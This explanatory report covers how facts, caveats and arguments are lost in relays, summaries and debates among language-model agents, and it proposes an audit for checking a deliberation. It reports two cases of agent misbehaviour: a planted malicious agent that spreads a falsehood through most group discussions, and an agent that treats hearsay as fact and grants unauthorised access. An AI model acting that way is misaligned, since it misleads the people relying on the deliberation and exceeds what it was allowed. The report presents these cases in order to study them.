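In an example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), an agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and its memory system records the promotion as a fact. Kwon calls this factwashing. A later step then gives Alice access she has no right to. Factwashing accounted for 55% of the faulty memory entries that came from conversational hearsay, but only 7% of those from business email. A deliberation in which agents report what others have told them is probably closer to hearsay than to business email.

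Repeated relays can also make a text sound less certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident. Their assertiveness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, initially spanned 4.81 points. After 100 steps they spanned 0.60 points, and all ten were close to 4.4. The tentative versions had become more assertive and the confident ones less so, so a reader could infer almost nothing from a final message's tone about how certain the original had been.

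A single summary can do much less damage. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that in only 10% to 13% of cases, summarizers completely lost the information about whether something had been verified. Small models that compressed text for storage in a memory lost it in 36% to 90% of cases. But if even the lower rates applied independently to each of five summaries, the information would survive 50% to 59% of the time.

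The way an agent writes a caveat affects how likely it is to survive summarizing. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the caveat in parentheses and one with the same caveat in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". Two Claude models then compressed the claims together with unrelated notes. Haiku 4.5 kept 30.3% of the labelled caveats and 14.4% of those in parentheses, while Sonnet 4.5 kept 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the parenthesis longer didn't help the caveat survive.

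Kwon's tightest limits allowed only 12 or 25 words for eight notes, far less room than a bridge summary with roughly one sentence per turn. The test also covered only one round of compression. Still, labels take up almost no space, so it makes sense to have agents give the source and certainty of each important claim in separate fields.

### Competing perspectives and arguments

Ghafouri and Ferrara's third text described three perspectives on how organizations should manage personal data, each involving trade-offs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 perspectives out of three remained, and only 59% of the messages still mentioned a trade-off. Frameworks and advice replaced wording such as "some argue". The messages often presented the disagreement between people as a list of factors to consider, but they rarely recommended one side.

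The figure of 0.91 probably exaggerates the loss. A perspective counted as present if the message contained at least two keywords from that perspective's list. Short messages are less likely to pass this test, and a good paraphrase can fail it. Kwon found a similar problem with word lists for hedges and attributions, which caught 66% of the hedges and 49% of the attributions in new text. On the other hand, a message can contain two keywords and still have lost the reasoning behind the perspective.

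The fourth study is the most relevant to deliberation, because it compared strong and weak arguments. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes, and four about letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. Each set had one strong and one weak argument on each side. They sent each set through the chain together, and also sent each argument through alone. For every argument, they listed eight words or phrases and measured what share remained.

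When the arguments traveled together, the strong ones kept 25% of their phrases and the weak ones 14%. Arguments for and against a proposal did about equally well. When each argument traveled alone, the difference between strong and weak nearly disappeared. Two of the weak arguments lost a lot in company:

| Argument | Strength | Phrases left, alone | Phrases left, with three others |
|---|---|---|---|
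| Environmental benefits of denser housing | Weak | 34% | 14% |
| The university's reputation | Weak | 38% | 15% |
| Free speech | Strong | 18% | 27% |
| Physical safety | Strong | 28% | 29% |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition filters out weaker but valid considerations. On average, weak arguments lost 15 percentage points from competition and strong ones lost 3, but with only eight arguments this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Length may also explain part of the loss, because four arguments together took up almost 300 words, so each had less room in a short final message than an argument passed on alone.

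Even the strong arguments lost three quarters of their phrases, but it is less clear how much of their meaning they lost. The sentence "Allowing apartments would increase supply and lower housing costs" contains only two of the eight phrases for the affordability argument (25%), yet it gives the main point. At 14%, about one phrase is left, which may do no more than mention the topic.

"Strong" here describes considerations that come readily to mind and that people find relevant. Ghafouri and Ferrara based the classification on earlier survey research and checked it with a language model. An argument can be weak in this sense and still be correct. The ambulance claim is probably strong, because most people immediately see why slower ambulances matter. A summary might keep it as "longer emergency response times" but drop the six minutes and the source. A caveat from the structural engineer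 that the load test took place only in dry weather would probably be weak, even if the whole decision depended on it. In the bridge discussion, it would also be competing with 90 turns instead of three other arguments.

### What human readers notice

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each type of text and had them read either the original or a version from the end of a chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. Readers of the final version also rated the information as less sufficient, but their support for the renovation was not significantly different.

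Readers' agreement that the text about the university speaker presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale. Their support for hosting the speaker hardly changed, but they were less confident in their position. The relayed sweetener texts seemed better than the originals. Credibility ratings rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a tentative text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one, and readers also found the level of confidence more appropriate.

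Readers sometimes notice that something is missing from a summary, but they can't be expected to know what. Someone judging the bridge discussion from its last summary might find it one-sided without suspecting that ambulances ever came up, or might just find it well written and convincing.

The final rewrite for a human reader can remove what earlier relays kept. In a further study with emotional social media posts, 96% of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious after 100 relays. After the model rewrote them for a human reader, only 27% were, and most of the others had become hopeful. These were personal posts about moving to a new city, so the result may not apply to warnings in a technical discussion. Still, it is a reason to give the decision-maker the original wording of serious objections along with the final report.

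### How much depends on the instructions

Gemini 3.0 Flash was asked to share "the important parts", which means leaving things out, so the 34% doesn't measure how much it could keep if asked to preserve everything.

Telling agents to be accurate can reduce how quickly a message drifts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations with language models, repeated an earlier telephone-game experiment with 20 texts and chains of 15 agents. The original prompt told agents to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the messages drifted from the source texts significantly faster. Their drift was not statistically distinguishable from the drift when agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079), although this doesn't show that the two prompts are equally bad. The experiment used GPT-3.5, a very old model, and newer ones may need less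 prompting to be accurate.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested other ways of reducing the damage. They had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news item about a lorry driver's fine ended up as a story about a small car that received compensation. Three changes helped:

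- Stricter prompts, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, preserved more of the facts.
- Lower temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is) also helped. Close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilized. At 1.0, the setting in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, it kept falling.
- Translating through French did much less damage than translating through Thai.

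Using several models in one chain often worsened the results, though a stronger model could partly make up for a weaker one. Mohamed and colleagues also had the models rephrase texts in English while preserving the full meaning. Accuracy fell more steadily in these rephrasing chains and had not clearly leveled off after 100 rounds, so the plateau in the library experiment isn't a general rule.

Using a low temperature and asking explicitly for every objection, its source and its degree of certainty should help with compaction, but a summarizer that has to reduce 72,000 tokens to 4,000 will still omit something. Models also differ in how much they shorten. When Wan and colleagues asked for brief descriptions of 100 news articles, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average and Gemini-3 wrote 146, so it is worth testing the model that will write the summaries.

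A relay could lose more than a debate does, because no agent in it replies to a claim, defends it or has a role that gives a reason to repeat it. It could also lose less, because no new material is added that could displace the claim, and agents in a debate can lose facts just by answering one another. The percentages from these chains are therefore poor predictions for a particular deliberation. The order in which things disappear is more likely to carry over, because it appears in experiments with quite different tasks.

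### Summarizing from the record

Software can let the summarizer read the full record instead of having it rewrite the previous summary. Liu tested this by giving the writer of each 300-character note the complete record of all earlier games, while the next agent still received only the note. Across all 56 games, gpt-6.1-sol's average score rose from 3.77 to 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for a single agent that kept its whole history. In the ten games where ordinary notes did worst, access to the record recovered 70% of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol, 82% for gpt-6-astra and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra.

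Changing the instructions achieved much less. In those ten games, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 with ordinary notes, 1.57 when Liu asked it to organize the note by what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, and 3.47 with the full record. Longer notes did help, and with 1,500 characters it scored 3.83. The agents had to work out the rules from several games, whereas an objection in a debate is already stated. A deliberation might therefore benefit less, but the record would at least give the summarizer another chance to include a claim it had missed.

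This would be affordable for the bridge discussion. The four compactions after the first would have to cover rounds 1 to 35, 1 to 52, 1 to 69 and 1 to 86, a total of 968,000 tokens. At $10 per million input tokens, that would cost about $10 if the agents shared one summary each time, before any surcharge for long inputs. The summarizer would need a larger context window than the agents, since the first 35 rounds alone are 140,000 tokens. Summaries also vary most for long inputs like these.

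The software can also avoid rewriting by keeping finished block summaries unchanged, as suggested earlier. *ConCise* (2026), which describes a method for answering questions in several steps, gives a theoretical argument for this. Let $Z$ be the facts established in round $k$, and $\sigma_t$ the summary after round $t$. If each summary uses only the previous summary and new material that doesn't repeat those facts, then

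$$I(Z;\sigma_t) \le I(Z;\sigma_{t-1}) \le \dots \le I(Z;\sigma_k),$$

where $I$ measures how much the summary reveals about the facts. The inequality doesn't prove that every rewrite loses something. It does show that no later summary can recover what an earlier one lost. If the software only adds new entries, each fact goes through a single compression.

The drawback is that the summaries keep growing. At the 500 to 1,400 tokens per round estimated earlier for block summaries, rounds 1 to 86 would take up between 43,000 and 120,000 tokens. The agents have room for 72,000 alongside their instructions and the latest five rounds. Concise summaries would fit, but the most detailed ones would fill the space after about 51 rounds. The software would then have to shorten the oldest summaries again or switch to a model with a larger context window.

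## Measuring which facts survive a discussion

Facts can drop out of a discussion even when nobody summarizes it. Measuring this requires a list of the facts the group started with and a check, after each round, of which ones the participants still mention. Wan and colleagues built such a test for language models, called DELIBTRACE, adapting an idea that psychologists tried on groups of students in the 1980s.

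### Unshared information in human groups

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, four neutral ones and four negative ones. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative, so A was the best choice for anyone who knew all the attributes.

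In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In others, each member read only part of them. In one version, each member saw two of A's eight positive attributes and all four negative ones. For B, each member saw all four positive attributes but only one negative one. The four members together still had all the information, and the experimenters warned them that the others might know things they didn't.

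Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion mostly reinforced what people already thought. In the version just described, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. In another version, members started with conflicting favorites. The experimenters expected this to help, but those groups did no better.

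Stasser and Titus explain this by what they call biased sampling. People mention only part of what they know, and a fact has more chances to come up if more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $n$ people know it, the probability that it comes up is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each member who knows a fact mentions it independently with probability $p = 0.3$, the group has a 76% chance of hearing a fact that all four members know and a 30% chance of hearing one that only one member knows. People are also more likely to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

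Later studies of human groups had similar results. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups discussed much more shared information (known to every member) than unshared information, and found the right answer less often when each member had only part of the evidence. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. Decision quality depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

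Language models have the same problem. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) turned the student experiment into HiddenBench, a set of 65 decision tasks, and ran it with 15 models. Groups with divided facts reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, they also added everything each agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently use the facts once they were shared, but didn't share them on their own.

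In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found much the same when they let agents discuss HiddenBench tasks freely and then had the same model decide from the messages. The model did worse with the full transcript than with no notes. Even a good summarizer can't preserve evidence that no agent mentioned.

The emergency planner in the bridge discussion did state the ambulance claim, so that case begins after it was shared. DELIBTRACE also has the agents state all their facts first, then tests what happens to those facts in the discussion that follows.

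### The DELIBTRACE procedure

Wan and colleagues used GPT-5 for all the preparation and scoring, but a person could do these steps by hand for a single discussion.

1. Choose a background text and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the city should close the bridge.
2. Split the text into atomic facts. These are short statements that each express one piece of information, make sense on their own and can be checked against the text. "The bridge opened in 1931 and carries 9,000 vehicles a day" becomes two facts.
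3. Merge facts that overlap and delete those unrelated to the main idea. The prompt allows at most 15 facts, although GPT-5 evidently went over this limit, since the news cases ended up with 15.8 on average.
4. Mark the critical facts. A fact is critical if leaving it out could change how people interpret the issue, which trade-offs they consider or how they answer the question.
5. Divide the facts into four overlapping subsets, each of which could plausibly be what one person knows. Every fact belongs to at least one subset, and no subset contains them all. Give each agent a subset and an opening position, yes or no.
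6. Have each agent write an opening post that mentions all its facts.
7. Run the rounds. In each round, give an agent the question, its own previous post and the latest posts of the agents connected to it. Ask for one paragraph with its updated view, and tell it to keep its known facts and the details of the event as far as possible.
8. After each round, show a judge model every post together with the full list of facts, and ask which facts the post clearly expresses. Paraphrases count, but partial matches don't. In a separate request, ask whether the author of the post would answer yes or no.

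The list has to stay the same throughout, or scores from different rounds aren't comparable. In a real deliberation, it makes more sense to build the list from the agents' opening turns than from a background text, because the claims worth tracking are the ones the agents made.

The experiments covered 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and Wan and colleagues picked cases on which human readers disagreed. Dilemmas averaged 11.8 facts, 7.6 of them critical, and news stories averaged 15.8 facts, 8.2 of them critical. Each agent started with five or six facts. All agents in a group ran on the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5. Each agent was connected to all the others, or the group formed a tree, in which an agent has at most three neighbors, or a chain, in which it has at most two. Every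 discussion lasted three rounds.

### Scoring retention

Let $B_i$ be the facts given to agent $i$ and $\hat B_i^{(j)}$ the facts the judge finds in its post after round $j$. DELIBTRACE compares such sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets have in common divided by the number of items in either:

$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}.$$

There are two retention scores, one for the whole system and one averaged over the $N$ agents:

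$$f_{\text{system}}^{(j)}=J\Big(\bigcup_i B_i,\ \bigcup_i \hat B_i^{(j)}\Big),\qquad f_{\text{agent}}^{(j)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J\big(B_i,\hat B_i^{(j)}\big).$$

The system score equals the share of facts that at least one agent still mentions, because the agents together start with every fact on the list and the judge can only pick facts from that list. If nine of the 12 facts appear somewhere in the latest posts, the score is 75%.

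The agent score is harder to interpret, because it also falls when an agent learns something. The table shows this for an agent that starts with four facts.

| What the agent does | Jaccard score | Share of its own facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps three facts, adopts none | 3/4 = 75% | 75% |
| Keeps three facts, adopts three from others | 3/7 = 43% | 75% |
| Keeps all four, adopts four from others | 4/8 = 50% | 100% |
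| Keeps two, adopts none | 2/4 = 50% | 50% |

The last two agents get the same score, although one has integrated eight facts and the other has forgotten half of what it knew.

In the news discussions, an average agent started with 3.8 of the 8.2 critical facts, so the agent score would have been only about 46% even if every agent had ended up mentioning all 8.2. The fully connected Qwen 3.5 groups scored 45.3% after the first round, when 92.4% of the critical facts were still somewhere in the posts. Wan and colleagues' finding that agent-level retention of critical facts fell by 60.5 to 84.8 percentage points therefore overstates the loss, and the system score is the better measure.

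One of their examples shows the effect. A woman has reminded her boyfriend many times to renew his passport, and asks whether it would be wrong to stop reminding him and go on their vacation alone. One agent started with six facts about the case. After the second round, its post contained two of them, plus one taken from another agent. It had kept 33% of its facts, but its score was 2/7, or 28.6%.

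To measure what a single agent forgets, one can divide by its own facts only:

$$\frac{|B_i\cap\hat B_i^{(j)}|}{|B_i|}.$$

*Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the DELIBTRACE study with two of the same authors, uses this kind of one-directional score. For each fact in the source, the researchers find the claim in the agent's text that best preserves it, rate the match from 0 to 1 and average the ratings. New claims don't lower the score, and a vague version of a fact earns partial credit.

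The system score counts a fact even if only one agent mentions it, though such a fact may carry little weight in the decision. Imel and colleagues found that models gave extra weight to facts attributed to many agents, even though these agents had simply received the same fact. In the setup closest to the student experiment, removing the labels that showed who held each fact raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. The number of agents that mention each fact is therefore worth recording along with the system score.

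### Measuring agreement

To see whether positions converge, Wan and colleagues calculate the entropy of the agents' stances. If $p(\theta)$ is the share of agents taking position $\theta$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{\theta\in\{\text{yes},\text{no}\}}p(\theta)\log p(\theta).$$

With logarithms to base 2, an even split gives an entropy of 1 and unanimity gives 0. For the five bridge agents, a 3–2 split gives 0.97 and a 4–1 split gives 0.72. Entropy doesn't depend on which side is ahead. If the group moved from 4–1 for closing the bridge to 4–1 against, the entropy would stay at 0.72, so the vote counts should be reported too.

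### How many facts survived

The opening posts contained practically all the critical facts. This is the share that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds:

| Model and topic | Everyone connected | Tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ethics | 46.5% | 35.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1, news | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3, ethics | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3, news | 64.8% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
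| Qwen 3.5, ethics | 78.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, news | 71.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

The loss ranged from 21.7% to just over 72%, and depended far more on the model than on how the agents were connected. Connecting all the agents to one another helped GPT-4.1 somewhat but made little difference for the other two models.

In the fully connected ethics discussions, GPT-4.1 groups retained 79% of the facts after one round, 60% after two and 46.5% after three, losing a little under a quarter of the remaining facts each round. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the loss would level off, as it did when a model relayed the library article.

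On news, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of critical facts when they didn't interact, compared with 67.8% in the full discussion. Wan and colleagues suggest that agents lose evidence as they respond to, summarize and align with one another. The agents may also just run out of space, since each reply is one paragraph long and in a discussion must also deal with everyone else's posts. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but a run with longer replies could.

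The agents were more likely to keep critical facts than other facts. In the fully connected news discussions, the averages imply that GPT-4.1 groups kept about 2.6 of 8.2 critical facts and about 0.6 of the 7.6 others. The surviving facts also tended to be more general than the lost ones, averaging 2.73 compared with 2.33 on a scale from 1 for fine detail to 5 for highly abstract.

Entropy also fell from round to round. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, so the groups may have been drifting toward the model's default answer. It is less clear whether agents agree more readily than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found more agreement among agents than among people on a logic puzzle, but less in a small second study with five groups.

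### Personas, mixed models and discussion rules

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions much further apart than telling them to be open-minded, but it had only small and inconsistent effects on how many facts survived. Strong disagreement is therefore not evidence that the facts are still in the discussion.

Choosing a model that retains facts well seems to help more than mixing different models. On news, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while groups that combined three GPT versions kept 35.7%. But fully connected groups running only on Gemini 3 kept 64.8%, and those running only on Qwen 3.5 kept 71.5%. The average of the three single-model results is 56.2%, so the mixed groups did about as well as one would expect from their members.

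Rules that push agents to contribute something different can make retention worse. Jiang and colleagues had five GPT-4o-mini agents discuss 40 news cases using four methods developed for human groups, including Delphi, in which a moderator passes anonymous feedback between rounds. They ran each method once with its full instructions and once with only its basic structure. On average, agents retained between 68% and 77% of the source with the basic structure, but between 51% and 69% with the full instructions. The full instructions also led to more distinct claims, and Jiang and colleagues think new details crowded out old ones in the limited space. Facts that an agent had dropped sometimes came back, but this raised retention by only about two percentage points on average.

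Wan and colleagues also tested the effect of a malicious agent. In fully connected GPT-4.1 discussions of news, they gave one agent a plausible falsehood and a position opposed to everyone else's. The falsehood appeared in 58.9% of the final system outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognized every falsehood when shown the whole article. Only 12.6% of the discussions that picked up the falsehood early ended without it.

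Retention of critical facts was 19.3% in these discussions. Wan and colleagues compare this with 46.5% without the malicious agent, but in their main results 46.5% is the figure for ethics. The figure for news is 32.2%, and comparing against that would make the malicious agent's effect about half as large.

### Whether the lost facts mattered

A lower retention score is not necessarily bad, because any group that reaches a conclusion has to leave things out. Somebody who reads 16 facts and reports the eight that matter has done something useful. In the passport discussion, for example, the agent's last post no longer mentions how long the passport had been expired, but it does mention "numerous reminders", which may be all a reader needs to judge the woman's behavior.

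To test whether the losses were harmful, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give readers a significantly wrong picture of the event. After the first round, the facts that at least one agent still mentioned were misleading in 31.0% of the ethics cases and 33.9% of the news cases. After the third round, these figures were 64.5% and 58.4%. The facts that every agent mentioned were misleading in about 97% of ethics cases and 90% of news cases from the first round on, probably because there were hardly any of them.

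Discussions that kept fewer facts were more often misleading, but the correlation was modest (−0.26 for ethics and −0.31 for news), so the share of facts kept explains less than a tenth of the variation. Which facts are missing seems to matter more than how many. A useful baseline would be how often GPT-5 flags a random selection of the same number of facts as misleading, since almost any incomplete account omits something that could be flagged.

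They also looked at final decisions, using dilemmas on which people largely agreed and which a single model had judged correctly from the full text. The majority of the agents got 19.2% of these cases wrong. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that lost facts caused the errors, because the agents started with assigned positions as well as partial information. The selection also favors the single model, which was right on every case by construction, so the discussion could not do better. A fairer test would include the cases the single model got wrong and count how many of them the discussion corrected.

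People don't fully agree on which facts are critical. Three annotators saw pairs of facts and chose the critical one in each. Their choices matched GPT-5's labels 76.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement among the annotators was 0.541, compared with 0.947 on which side a post took. This disagreement matters more for a single discussion than for an average over a thousand cases, because one disputed fact out of eight changes a discussion's score by 12 points. For a real decision, the people responsible should mark the critical facts themselves before the discussion starts. They should also look at retention of all facts, not just the critical ones.

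Even perfect labels would not show which conclusion the surviving facts support together. Imel and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which facts to pass on to a decision model, and found that accuracy depended on the balance of the remaining evidence rather than on the rule. Suppose there are nine equally important facts about the bridge, five in favor of closing it and four against. A discussion that keeps three in favor and two against retains 56% of the facts, and they still favor closing the bridge. One that keeps two in favor and all four against retains 67%, but those facts favor keeping it open, even though all of them are true.

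A more direct test is to compare the answer a model gives when it has all the evidence with the answer it gives after reading only what the agents passed on, as Chu and Shen (2026) do in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. In one of their tasks, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. The group got 44 of 60 cases right when the agents exchanged only their estimates of whether the product matched the order, and all 60 when they passed on the specifications. Agents that exchange only votes or confidence levels can therefore lose decisive evidence even if they all report honestly.

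The same comparison can also show when a model receives the facts but doesn't use them properly, which a high retention score wouldn't reveal. With the full text of a 1,024-entry table in view, a model looked up the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases, and it needed a larger reasoning allowance to get all 25 right.

For the bridge, one could give a fresh model all the claims from round 1, give another copy only those that still appear in the last round, and ask both for a decision with reasons. If their decisions or main reasons differ over several runs, the missing claims probably mattered.

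### Applying the method to longer discussions

Three rounds of one-paragraph posts are far too short to fill a context window, so DELIBTRACE mainly measures facts that agents stop repeating. Its percentages are weak evidence of how much a summarizer would remove.

The agents in these experiments also couldn't reread earlier rounds, whereas the bridge agents can until the first compaction. The bridge agents might lose facts more slowly, or they might stop mentioning them just as fast but still use them when voting. The scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because the judge evaluates only what agents write.

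The judge's strictness also affects the result. If an agent replaces "six more minutes per ambulance trip" with "worse emergency access", the fact counts as lost because a partial match scores nothing. That rule is right for a figure on which the decision depends, but too strict for background. Recording full matches, partial matches and missing facts separately would show how much of the measured loss is only a loss of detail.

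Another limitation is that the largest losses come from GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, and current models may do better or worse. It is therefore worth testing the intended models before a long deliberation, in one short run with only the latest posts in view and another with the opening posts included in every round. If retention is much higher in the second run, keeping the opening claims in view is worth the extra tokens. If it is equally low in both, the agents are failing to use claims that are still in view, and the software will have to do more than display them. Wan and colleagues suggest shared evidence ledgers and checks before a group settles on its answer.

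## Checking a discussion for contradictions and unanswered arguments

A retention score shows which facts the agents still mention, but not whether anyone responded to those facts. Checking that requires reading the complete record claim by claim, which also shows which agents contradicted themselves.

### An audit of the finished record

1. **List the claims.** Write down each claim with its speaker, its round and its exact wording. Put one piece of information in each entry, and enter a claim once even if the speaker repeats it.
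2. **Find the last relevant reply.** A relevant reply accepts the claim, disputes it, limits it or explains why it doesn't matter for the decision. Merely repeating the claim or thanking the speaker doesn't count. The last reply is the one to look for because an agent may have withdrawn an earlier one.
3. **Mark the status.** A claim is conceded if the last reply accepts it, answered if the reply responds in any other way, and unanswered if there is no reply. An answered claim may still be correct, since a poor reply counts too.
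4. **Look for reversals.** Compare each agent's turns with its own earlier ones. A reversal is a changed position on the main question, or a pair of claims that can't both be true, such as a load limit of 12 tons in round 2 and 20 tons in round 9. Then check whether the agent gave a reason. New evidence or a specific argument counts, but "having considered the discussion" doesn't.

Some entries for the bridge discussion might look like this:

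| Claim | Speaker and round | Last relevant reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the bridge lengthens ambulance trips | Emergency planner, 1 | None | Unanswered |
| Trucks will have no route to the port | Residents' representative, 1 | Traffic planner, 3: the ring road is open to trucks | Answered |
| The load test took place only in dry weather | Structural engineer, 2 | Budget officer, 6: agrees and adds money for a second test | Conceded |

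Two rates summarize the result:

$$\text{unanswered rate}=\frac{\text{unanswered claims}}{\text{answered}+\text{conceded}+\text{unanswered claims}}$$

$$\text{unexplained reversal rate}=\frac{\text{reversals without a reason}}{\text{all reversals}}$$

Suppose the record contains 40 claims, six of them first made in the last round. Nobody had a chance to answer those six, so they belong in a separate list. Of the other 34 claims, 20 were answered, three were conceded and 11 were unanswered, which gives an unanswered rate of 32%. If the agents reversed themselves five times and gave no reason for two of those reversals, the unexplained reversal rate is 40%.

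Both rates need their counts next to them. With only five reversals, reclassifying one changes the rate by 20 points. The unanswered rate also treats a remark about paint color the same as the ambulance claim, so it makes sense to calculate a second rate for the critical claims alone. (Numerical scores for argument strength are another option.)

It helps to record how long the other agents could still read each unanswered claim. The ambulance claim was in every agent's input from round 2 to round 23. The other four agents wrote 88 turns without replying to it, so compaction can't explain why they ignored it during those rounds.

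Reversals are easier to find if the agents report them. The debate prompt in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) requires each agent to state in every round whether it has changed its position, and why. It also tells agents not to change their answer just because others disagree.

A model can do much of the audit if it gets one claim at a time and has to quote the reply it found, so that a person can check the quotation. But models agree less on labels that require more interpretation. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) used judge models to identify cases in which an agent acted on outdated information despite having the update in its context. On one dataset, two passes by the same judge agreed with a kappa of 0.67 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement with a judge from a different model family was only 0.37.

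### What silence shows

Competitive debaters call an argument "dropped" if the other side never answers it, and judges often treat it as conceded. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this rule in 60 policy debates among ten models. They told the debaters that "Dropped arguments are considered conceded" and that judges would discount a reply to an early argument if it came only in the final speech.

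The rule makes sense in a contest, where each side wants to win and knows the rule. A side that leaves a damaging argument unanswered probably had no good answer or made a mistake. In a deliberation, agents may be silent because they agree, think the point is irrelevant, or overlooked it. So closing the bridge might not delay ambulances, even though nobody answered the claim that it would. Treating silence as agreement would also reward an agent for making more claims than the others can answer. The audit therefore marks a claim as conceded only if somebody explicitly accepts it.

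Prasad and Nguyen gave the judges more careful instructions than they gave the debaters. For each dropped argument, a judge must first assess its logic and evidence "as if it had not been dropped", and only then consider whether the missing reply significantly weakens the side that failed to give it. A judge of the bridge discussion could likewise first ask how well the ambulance service's figures support the six-minute delay, and then whether that delay would change the decision.

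The judges also had to refer to every speech at least once in their reasoning, which makes an early one harder to overlook. Their verdicts were still unreliable. Six AI judges evaluated each debate, and all six agreed in only 23 of 60. The side opposing the motion won about 72% of the time, although the topics were meant to be balanced. Prasad and Nguyen therefore didn't base their main findings on the verdicts. They also didn't compare different rules for dropped arguments, so it's unclear whether the two-step instruction leads to better judgments.

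The debaters' confidence isn't a good guide to which arguments haven't been refuted either. On average, they rated their chance of winning at 73% after the opening speeches and 83% after the final ones. In 62% of debates, both sides ended up above 75%.

### More turns without more answers

Agents can use later turns to repeat earlier arguments, so a longer discussion won't necessarily address the open points. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debate 71 motions in six languages. Each debate had eight turns, and the agents received the debate history at every turn, so lost context can't explain the repetition.

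A separate model extracted up to four claims from each turn. Lai then converted each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding, $z$) and compared it with every claim from earlier turns. The score of claim $c$ is its similarity to the closest earlier claim $c'$:

$$r(c)=\max_{c'\ \text{earlier}} z(c)\cdot z(c').$$

One debate included the claim in turn 4 that the quality of art "can be assessed objectively" and the claim in turn 6 that it "can be evaluated objectively". This pair of claims scored 0.997.

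Scores rose over the course of the debates. Some of the increase is automatic, because a late claim has more earlier claims that it might resemble. A high score also doesn't prove that a claim is redundant, since a rebuttal often resembles the claim it attacks. Lai had a model classify 200 English and Chinese pairs from the most similar tenth:

| What the later claim does | Both languages | English | Chinese |
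|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the earlier claim without adding anything | 28.5% | 40% | 17% |
| Disputes or answers it | 35% | 28% | 42% |
| Refines or extends it | 36.5% | 32% | 41% |

Similarity scores can therefore help an auditor find possible replies to a claim, but somebody still has to read them.

For 20 of the motions, Lai also had a judge model rate the debate after four, six and eight turns. It rated the quality of the available arguments at about 8.2 out of 10 after four turns, and the score did not detectably rise after that. With so few motions and scores this close to the maximum, the test could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that doubling a debate's length makes it more complete.

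Asking each speaker for at least one new argument, example or consideration reduced repetition in all six languages. It also raised the judge's rating of how well speakers engaged with each other by 0.7 points in English, but the gain in Chinese was only 0.1 and not significant. New arguments can also add to the number of unanswered ones. Repeating the audit at intervals can show whether extra rounds are helping. If the same 11 claims in the bridge discussion are unanswered after rounds 10 and 20, the agents answered none of them in the ten rounds between.

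### Why agents reverse themselves

If the structural engineer supports closing the bridge in round 5 and opposes it in round 30, there are at least four possible causes:

- **Persuasion:** another agent's reasoning changed the engineer's answer.
- **Conformity:** the engineer followed the others' positions, regardless of their reasons.
- **Random variation:** the engineer would sometimes have given a different answer even if nobody else had spoken.
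- **Loss of the earlier statement:** round 5 was no longer in the engineer's input, so the model formed a new opinion without it.

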